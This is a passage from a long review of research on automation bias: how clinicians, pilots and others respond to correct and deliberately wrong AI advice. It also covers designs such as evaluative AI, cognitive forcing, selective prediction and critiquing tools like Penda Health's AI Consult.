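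Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But a participant who didn't know how the researchers had picked the questions could reasonably expect a language model to be good at film trivia, and some newer models did often answer most of these questions correctly. When mistakes carry no penalty, a doubtful answer is no worse than a blank. The participants' high confidence is harder to excuse. The experiments don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the aid were usually right, or if a mistake could hurt someone.

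Experiments by Shaw and Nave also changed an AI's accuracy without telling participants. Those who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. According to PsyPost, Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool to help with their own reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", in which they adopt the machine's judgement as their own.

### Doctors and planted errors

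Some experiments have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. These were error-free for one group, but for the other the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

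Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

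These averages probably understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, a 14-point difference overall means a loss of about 28 points on the cases with planted errors. But the trial had no group without AI. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis alone could get it right with good advice and miss it with bad advice. The 14 points therefore include help that doctors failed to get, as well as harm that the AI caused.

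The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, but incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning with a newer model. It randomised 72 doctors with AI training, who all had access to ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lower end of that interval would be a small benefit, but the result suggests that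 some of the harm comes from doctors not knowing which recommendations to check.

The largest drops come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

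| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are much larger than the 7% in the pathology study, but the two figures measure different things. The mammography figures in the final column include only cases with wrong suggestions, whereas the pathology figure gives negative consultations as a share of all estimates. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Radiologists in a hospital would have a similar experience after using a good system for a few weeks, although it probably wouldn't then be wrong in 30% of cases.

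### When a person and a machine together do better than either

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. If acc is the share of correct decisions, it requires

acc(together) > the larger of acc(person) and acc(machine)

This is a demanding standard. An aid might raise a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 85%, but there is no complementarity if the aid alone is right 90% of the time.

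*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. The combination did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, and results were better on content-creation tasks. It tended to outperform both when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

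One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept help with it. When the AI is better, a person can lose accuracy by overruling it when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence of how often current models outperform their users. But if models have improved more than their users, the pattern suggests that complementarity on decision tasks may have become harder to achieve.

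### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misuse advice by failing to notice that it repeats what they already know, an error economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan that suggests cancer, but the patient's history suggests an old infection. An AI that has only the scan also reports cancer. If she treats this as an independent second opinion, she counts the shadow twice, and it may outweigh the history.

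Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model the problem for decisions with two possible answers. Each party has some pieces of evidence, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Let ℓ_H be the strength of the person's evidence and ℓ_A the strength of the AI's, with positive numbers favouring one answer and negative numbers the other. A person who ignores the overlap adds them up:

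ℓ = ℓ_H + βℓ_A

Here β is how much the person trusts the AI, and β = 1 means they do not discount its evidence. The person picks an answer based on the sign of ℓ.

Write τ_H and τ_A for how much evidence the person and the AI have. When β = 1, the model implies that the AI makes the person less accurate if

τ_A < (2λ − 1)τ_H

If the person already knows 90% of the AI's evidence, the AI harms accuracy unless it has at least 80% as much evidence as the person. Below that level, its new evidence doesn't make up for the person counting the shared evidence twice. At the same overlap, once the AI has about 7% more evidence than the person, it does better alone than the two do together. A person who understood the overlap and weighed everything correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it.

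However, the harm in this model is small. If someone is right 76% of the time alone, the worst possible AI at 90% overlap and β = 1 lowers their accuracy to about 75.1%. Even if the AI has no new evidence, their accuracy falls to about 74.8% at worst. The loss could be larger if they trust the AI more than its evidence justifies.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from the ChatBench study, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers answered first alone, then again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers in the analysis, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

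The workers mainly under-relied on the AI, giving its evidence only about 28% of the weight it should get under the model. At that weight, the AI could make workers less accurate only if the overlap exceeded about 86%, even if they ignored overlap completely. Kong and colleagues estimate that the overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for workers who used it. A simulated rule that followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, instead of the workers' 70%, raised their accuracy to 87.7%. The same kind of rule made workers with Llama slightly less accurate, perhaps because they could read its answers and spot poor reasoning.

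*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's news report on the research, opens with the danger that people will not notice when an AI tells them something they already know. That danger comes from the theory, and the ChatBench data contain little sign of it. Overlap could be much greater for a radiologist and a model that look at the same scan, but the data don't test this. Kong and colleagues warn that estimates from online workers may not carry over to medicine.

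### Losing skill

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens to people's skills after months with an aid. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

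The drop is worrying because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study was observational, so it may reflect differences between the patients examined without the AI in the two periods, or a change in the doctors' workload. The paper supports tracking doctors' unaided performance in hospitals more strongly than it supports the claim that three months with an AI lowers their detection rate by a fifth.

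A similar effect may occur outside medicine. MIT News reports a study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news unaided.

Loss of skill also distorts the usual measure of harm, the rate of negative consultations. A negative consultation requires a correct first answer. If doctors who use an aid for years become worse at working alone, the aid will have fewer correct answers to overturn, and the rate could fall. A hospital might conclude that its doctors had become more careful, when they had become less able to notice the aid's mistakes. Loss of skill also weakens the safeguard designers intend when they leave the final decision to a person, because overriding the aid requires some idea of the right answer.

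### Experts and the cost of ignoring good advice

The case against advisory aids is weaker than the worst results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 studies of people using AI for analysis and decisions. Many of the studies it discusses found automation bias, but others found little or none. For aids that suggest a single option, findings conflict on whether experts in the field are prone to it at all. Ziadeh and Knoche think many of the contradictions arise because researchers describe tasks poorly, leave out realistic context and seldom test the people who would use the system.

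Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Experts doing their usual kind of task have more knowledge to weigh against a machine's advice. The pathologists rarely moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to match the AI's, and they gave their own first estimates slightly more weight than the AI's. The very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions much more often than their junior colleagues, but still got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

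Ignoring good advice also harms patients. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. A hospital that withheld the model from such students to prevent automation bias would give up a large gain in diagnostic accuracy. The gain is probably smaller for specialists, who already know more rheumatology.

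Doctors don't always get this benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results when the economist Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. Under-reliance could explain these results, but so could poor questions to the model or awkwardly presented answers. Whether people choose AI over a human depends on how capable they think the AI is and how much they feel the task needs personal treatment, according to an analysis of 163 studies summarised by MIT Sloan (2025).

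### When reliance is the wrong measure

Studies usually label reliance as right or wrong using the correct answer, which a doctor doesn't have when she decides. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. Doctor A always follows it and makes ten errors, all of which count as over-reliance. Doctor B overrides it in 20 cases where it is right and five where it is wrong, and her own answer is correct only in those five. She over-relies on the aid half as often as Doctor A but makes 25 errors in total. If neither doctor could tell which ten cases the aid would get wrong, Doctor A used it sensibly.

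A fairer test is whether people followed advice that was likely to be right given the information they had. Kong and colleagues cite work by Guo and others that does this by comparing people's decisions with those of someone who weighs the same evidence correctly. This comparison is hard to make outside a laboratory because doctors have information that the researcher never sees. A doctor who rejects a recommendation may be ignoring good evidence, or may have better evidence from talking to the patient.

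The measure can fail completely if the aid and the clinician are doing different tasks. In the pathology study, both estimated the same percentage, so it made sense to ask whether the expert moved towards the AI. But suppose a program recommends ceftriaxone because it has the best balance of treatment failures and allergic reactions. The doctor prescribes levofloxacin because the patient is going home and can take it as a tablet, whereas ceftriaxone needs an injection. Her choice would count as under-reliance in a study that took the program's answer as correct, even though she was considering whether the patient could follow the treatment, which the program did not take into account. The same objection applies to treating every disagreement between a judge and a risk score as a failure to use the score. In such cases it is better to compare outcomes with and without the aid.

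Researchers learn even less from acceptance rates when an aid limits choices than when it predicts outcomes. Under a strict limit, people can choose only from the options the aid allows, so compliance is 100% whether the limit is good or bad. If the aid wrongly excludes an option, the person has made no error of judgement, and researchers can find the harm only if they know what that person would have chosen from the full list. People can still over-rely on the aid when choosing among the remaining options, if they assume that the computer has already checked them.

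## Helping people reason while leaving every option open

Some designers try to reduce automation bias by changing what a decision aid shows and when, while still letting the person choose from the full set of options (A in the notation for the three roles).

| Design | What the person sees, in order | Error the designer wants to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative AI | The case, then evidence for and against the answers the person wants to examine | Fixing on the machine's answer and neglecting others |
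| Deciding first | The case, then the advice once the person has given a first answer | Anchoring on the advice |
| Waiting | The case, then a delay, then the advice | Accepting advice before thinking about the case |
| Asking | The case, then the advice if the person requests it | Following advice out of habit |
| Continuous support | Hints about the options before anything goes wrong | Starting from a recommendation and missing what it leaves out |
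| Feedback on a rationale | The person's own written plan, then comments on it | Gaps in the person's reasoning |
| Selective prediction | Advice in some cases, a notice that the aid has withheld it in others | Following advice that is probably wrong |
| Coarser signals | A category such as "likely" instead of an exact probability | Trusting a confident figure without checking |

### Evidence in place of an answer

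Miller explains evaluative AI by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. A doctor with a tool like Prudence might propose pneumonia, read which findings support it and which don't, and then try heart failure. The tool could help her shorten a long list of diagnoses, but it wouldn't pick one.

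The argument relies on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each. When a machine makes a recommendation, doctors have to judge its reasoning as well as the patient's illness. Miller expects evidence about doctors' own hypotheses to help them with the diagnosis itself.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a finding x favours a hypothesis h over the alternatives:

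woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, 60% of patients with pneumonia have a crackling sound in the lungs, compared with 20% of similar patients without pneumonia. Hearing the sound triples the odds of pneumonia, so a doctor who had put the chance at 20% should raise it to about 43%. Weights from independent findings can be added together.

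The doctor can also disregard evidence she knows to be irrelevant, such as dense hair that a model might give weight to in a photograph of a skin lesion. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence in such photographs for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 people online whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

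| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three price bands, no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on all three bands also gave better probability estimates than the other groups, and they took no longer. But a model that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Suppose, generously, that everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer found the right one. Replacing the prediction with evidence on all three bands would then gain about 21 correct answers in every 100 cases where the model is wrong, and lose about 7 in every 100 where it is right. On those figures, the change improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about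 76% of the time. (People might also respond differently to a more accurate model.)

Evidence can mislead people as badly as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence on the medium band supported it, and there was strong evidence against the high band. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

The participants in this experiment saw all the evidence by default, so they didn't have to propose hypotheses. Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) came closer to the original idea by letting people choose when to open the evidence. In it, 375 people read 20 facts about each of four strangers and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored their estimates by the average squared gap from the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The evaluative group, which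 could open the evidence, scored 0.230, people without AI 0.200 and people with a bare recommendation 0.173, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The evaluative group took about 52 seconds per stranger, compared with 41 for each of the other groups, and only 63% of its members opened the evidence in every round.

This was a hard test for evaluative AI because there were only two possible answers. Evidence for one was evidence against the other, and there was no neglected third hypothesis to discover. The model scored 0.178 and people scored 0.200 without it, so they also had little to learn from it.

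An aid can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the designs, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI did. People who explored evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

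Benk and Miller regard the lower standard as a hidden bias, which in a forensic laboratory could lead to false accusations. They measure the standard as

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. When c is 0, people miss real themes as often as they accept false ones. The baseline without AI was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to accept a theme. Recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, so they brought the two error rates closer together. That would be harmful if false accusations were the main worry, but could be helpful in screening for a dangerous disease.

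The experiments on evaluative AI all used members of the public instead of the accountable experts it is meant for. Miller also co-authored the two studies with more favourable results.

### Making people think before they see advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they decide, so they think about the case instead of going with their first reaction. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

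Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested substitutions and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its advice immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, or showed it only if they clicked a button.

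| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, and it made almost no difference to accuracy over all questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. This is a rough calculation that the researchers didn't test. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, and that drop wasn't statistically significant.

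Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI and liked the system slightly less, though neither difference was significant. People who rated trust and preference higher tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction scores would have been a poor guide to which design protected people from the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also looked at whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers on the full task from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't significant. Both groups improved at choosing the ingredient to remove.

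Later work shows that forcing can also make people ignore good advice. Another form of forcing gives people an explanation but hides the recommendation, which had helped them learn in earlier experiments. When Le and colleagues tried this with house prices, it reduced over-reliance, but people disagreed with the model in 41% of the cases where it was right. They struggled to interpret evidence without knowing which price it supported. Le and colleagues also cite experiments in which radiologists who gave their own answer first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

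### Supporting the work before the decision

An alternative to forcing people to think alone is to help them with the early stages of a decision, such as gathering information, so that they have formed their own view by the time they have to choose.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. The researchers built four versions of an aid:

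- The recommendation version appeared only after an emergency and suggested up to three airports.
- The continuous version ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but never recommended one. In an emergency, the highlights changed to suit it. A crosswind of 16 knots might not matter normally, for example, but could be critical after an engine failure.
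- The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline version showed information about airports in an emergency, with neither hints nor recommendations.

Each pilot faced three situations. In one, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the versions of the aid that made recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover was close and had good weather, but other flights to Hamburg would also be diverting there, and the aid did not take traffic into account. A pilot who started from the recommendation could check Hanover's runway and weather, find nothing wrong, and miss the traffic problem, which they might have noticed if they had started by thinking about the closure.

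Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, though this reasoning could be disrupted. A later summary by some of the same researchers reports that pilots accepted continuous support better than recommendations and relied on it less when it was inadequate. Pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations, plausibly because they had already done much of the work before the emergency.

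The pilots' spoken reasoning offers some support for this explanation. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, at least five pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared earlier in the flight. At least six with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of those who had recommendations alone. But when Hamburg closed, at least seven pilots in every group came up with options of their own, so recommendations didn't stop them from looking further. The groups were small, and differences of a few pilots could be due to chance.

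Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that gives pathologists similar help. It directs them to areas of an image that might contain a tumour, without revealing how the model classified those areas. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in those areas can be fairly confident that the rest of the image has no tumour either.

Language models can also respond to the reasons behind a plan. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to choose investments from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old. With one aid, participants wrote down what they planned to buy or sell and why. GPT-4o then commented on matters such as risk and overlap between funds, and participants could revise the plan before trading. With the other aid, GPT-4o recommended specific trades on request. Everyone used both aids, in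 random order.

| | Comments on their own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Found the aid helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

Writing the plan took an average of 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time. With comments, 23% of people's final trades differed from their written plans. With recommendations, 45% of trades came directly from the model's suggestions. These results are consistent with people keeping more control when they write first, although they can also change a plan for reasons unrelated to the comments.

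Reicherts and colleagues report slightly better outcomes with comments, but the evidence is weak. Portfolios gained an average of 3.0 countries with comments and 2.3 with recommendations, while the balance across industries improved slightly more with recommendations. Results varied much more between participants than between the two kinds of support, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred overall.

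### Withholding advice

With selective prediction, an aid gives advice only when the advice is likely to help. In a simple version, the aid computes a confidence score s(x) for each case and shows its prediction only if s(x) is at least a threshold t. Researchers usually evaluate such systems in simulations, which assume that people do as well when the aid withholds advice as they would without the aid.

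Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The cases described hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. Each condition has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

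The results below cover only the conditions for which the system judged the prediction potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Saw the predictions | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding the predictions recovered 5 of them. All of that improvement came from fewer unnecessary treatments. With predictions withheld, clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw wrong advice, and 11 percentage points more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues found similar trends in the diagnoses. They warn that in respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have, so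 higher accuracy could still mean worse care.

Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have made the other conditions come to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure while the pneumonia score is withheld, a doctor may stop looking once she has attributed the breathlessness to heart failure.

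The study had no group that treated the last six patients without AI, so some of the change from the first three could reflect tiredness or practice. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A working system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would sometimes show a wrong prediction because the model assigned it high confidence.

Experience may reduce the problem. Clinicians who had used decision support before regained all of their lost accuracy when the AI withheld predictions, and their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI. But the comparison was exploratory, and those clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians.

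### Giving less precise advice

Economists have also proposed making advice coarser instead of withholding it. For example, the aid might report "likely" instead of 95%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly and without effort can't gain from this, because they could ignore the extra detail. Coarser advice can help people who would stop looking for their own evidence after seeing a near-certain prediction.

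Suppose a doctor checks a patient's notes only when the aid has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and that checking makes her right 98% of the time. In half of her cases the aid's answer is 95% likely to be right, and in the other half 70%. If she sees these figures, she checks only the uncertain cases and is right 96.5% of the time overall. If the aid calls every answer "likely", she knows only that such answers are right 82.5% of the time, so she checks every case. She is then right 98% of the time but does twice as much checking.

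The same change could also do harm. If the two figures were 95% and 87%, the average would be 91%, so she would check nothing and her accuracy would fall from 96.5% to 91%. So before choosing how much detail to remove, a designer has to know when doctors decide to check.

### The cost in time and effort

The main objection to these designs is that they require more effort from people, who may resent it or try to avoid it. Evidence without a recommendation added about 20 seconds to each decision in the word task, and comments on a written plan doubled the time investors took. A doctor who sees dozens of patients a day may not have the extra time. She could also learn to type any first answer just to see the advice, which would defeat the purpose of asking for one.

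One reply is that such designs are for decisions rare and important enough to justify the effort. Miller limits evaluative AI to these cases, and nine extra minutes are worth it for a better ten-year investment. The pilots' faster decisions also suggest that designers can move some of the effort to a quieter time. The extra time isn't inevitable, since Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time.

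People don't always prefer the easier tool, either. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about daily use, because choosing between imaginary friends has no consequences. The even split among the investors is more informative because they had used both aids, although they were volunteers and had no patients waiting.

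The extra effort these designs require often fails to produce more correct decisions overall. Cognitive forcing helped when the AI was wrong but left average accuracy almost unchanged, and two of the three tests of evaluative AI found no significant gain in accuracy. A hospital could ask doctors for extra thought only when the aid is likely to be wrong, which would save time and preserve more of the benefit of good advice. But the hospital would then depend on the aid to identify its own mistakes, and doctors might check even less carefully when they weren't asked for extra thought.

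## Checking a choice after the human has made it

A critiquing system comments on a choice only after the person has made it. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines such systems as programs that take a problem and the user's partial or final solution and return a critique of that solution. Whereas an adviser computes its recommendation g(x) from the case x alone, a critiquing system computes a comment k(x, a) from the case and the option a the person picked. It shows nothing if it finds no fault.

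If a doctor were treating a man whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a system that gives advice would display "ceftriaxone" before she had thought about the case. A critiquing system would warn her about the allergy only after she ordered amoxicillin. If she ordered doxycycline, it would show nothing, even if its designer preferred levofloxacin, because doxycycline is a reasonable choice.

A critiquing program needs less knowledge than an adviser because it only has to recognise faults, not rank every option. DRDC Valcartier recommends critiquing for open-ended work, where designers can't build in complete knowledge, and for users unwilling to hand over the decision. Critiquing also takes less effort than making people reason through every case before they see advice, because the program interrupts them only when it finds something wrong.

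### Fewer commission errors, but silence can mislead

Critiquing should reduce commission errors because the doctor has no machine answer to copy while she is forming a view. By the time a comment appears, she has her own reasons to weigh against it. She can still make a commission error if the comment is wrong and leads her to give up a good choice.

Omission errors are harder to prevent. A program that gives no warning may have checked the order and found no fault, but it may also have lacked the relevant knowledge or data, or still be running. A doctor who takes its silence as approval may stop looking for problems herself.

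### Early critiquing systems in medicine

Around 1980, Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale (not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI), built ATTENDING, an early medical example. An anaesthetist entered a patient's problems and a plan for the anaesthetic, and the program described the plan's risks and possible alternatives.

ONCOCIN, a Stanford program for cancer chemotherapy, at first recommended treatments to doctors, who found it annoying to override them when their own plans differed only slightly. In 1983 Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe described a critiquing version, in which the doctor entered a plan first and the program commented only on important differences between that plan and its own.

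The best early test of this approach came from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because the wrong donor blood could cause a dangerous reaction. The technologist tests the patient's blood against cells of known types and rules out antibodies one by one. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995), two groups of technologists worked on four such cases, one with a program that critiqued their work and the other with no decision support. The group with the program had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005).

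In a fuller account, published in *Human Factors* in 1999, the team reported that technologists using AIDA misdiagnosed none of the cases it was competent to judge. On the one case outside its competence, they still made mistakes, but fewer than the control group. AIDA commented on their steps as they worked, as well as on their final answers, so it may have led them to do routine checks that helped even when it couldn't judge the conclusion.

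Finding out whether critiquing is better than other kinds of help requires comparing it with them, not only with no support. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a 1990s study that the journal later posted online, made such a comparison in a pilot with 32 certified technologists. One version of the program completed parts of the analysis when asked, and the other critiqued technologists while they did the whole analysis themselves. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis. The pilot was small, but the result fits the idea that people notice a program's mistakes more easily when they are doing the work themselves.

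### AI Consult in Kenya

Language models have made it possible to critique a much wider range of decisions. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its tool, AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit and shows one of three colours:

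- Green is a tick, meaning that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for safety-critical concerns. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can then leave the decision unchanged, so it is a soft stop.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. His heart rate was high, so the tool showed an alert to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

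An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the notes automatically when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. This was too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications.

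At first, Penda's tool showed nothing when it had no concerns, and its designers found that clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The green tick solved this, but it also made the absence of an alert look more like approval.

#### Errors in diagnosis and treatment

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits (the paper's headline figure is 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

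In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. By these figures, raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

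OpenAI had an interest in a good result. It funded the study, supplied the model, selected the physician raters, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed several of the paper's authors. The raters didn't know which group each visit came from, which protects against one kind of bias, but they could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

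The alerts had little effect until Penda's managers worked to get clinicians to act on them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left about as many visits "in red", with a serious concern unresolved, as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and wasn't statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, arranged coaching by colleagues and told clinicians how their rate of visits left in red compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the managers' efforts.

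There was also a cost in time. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

#### What a green tick was worth

Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings:

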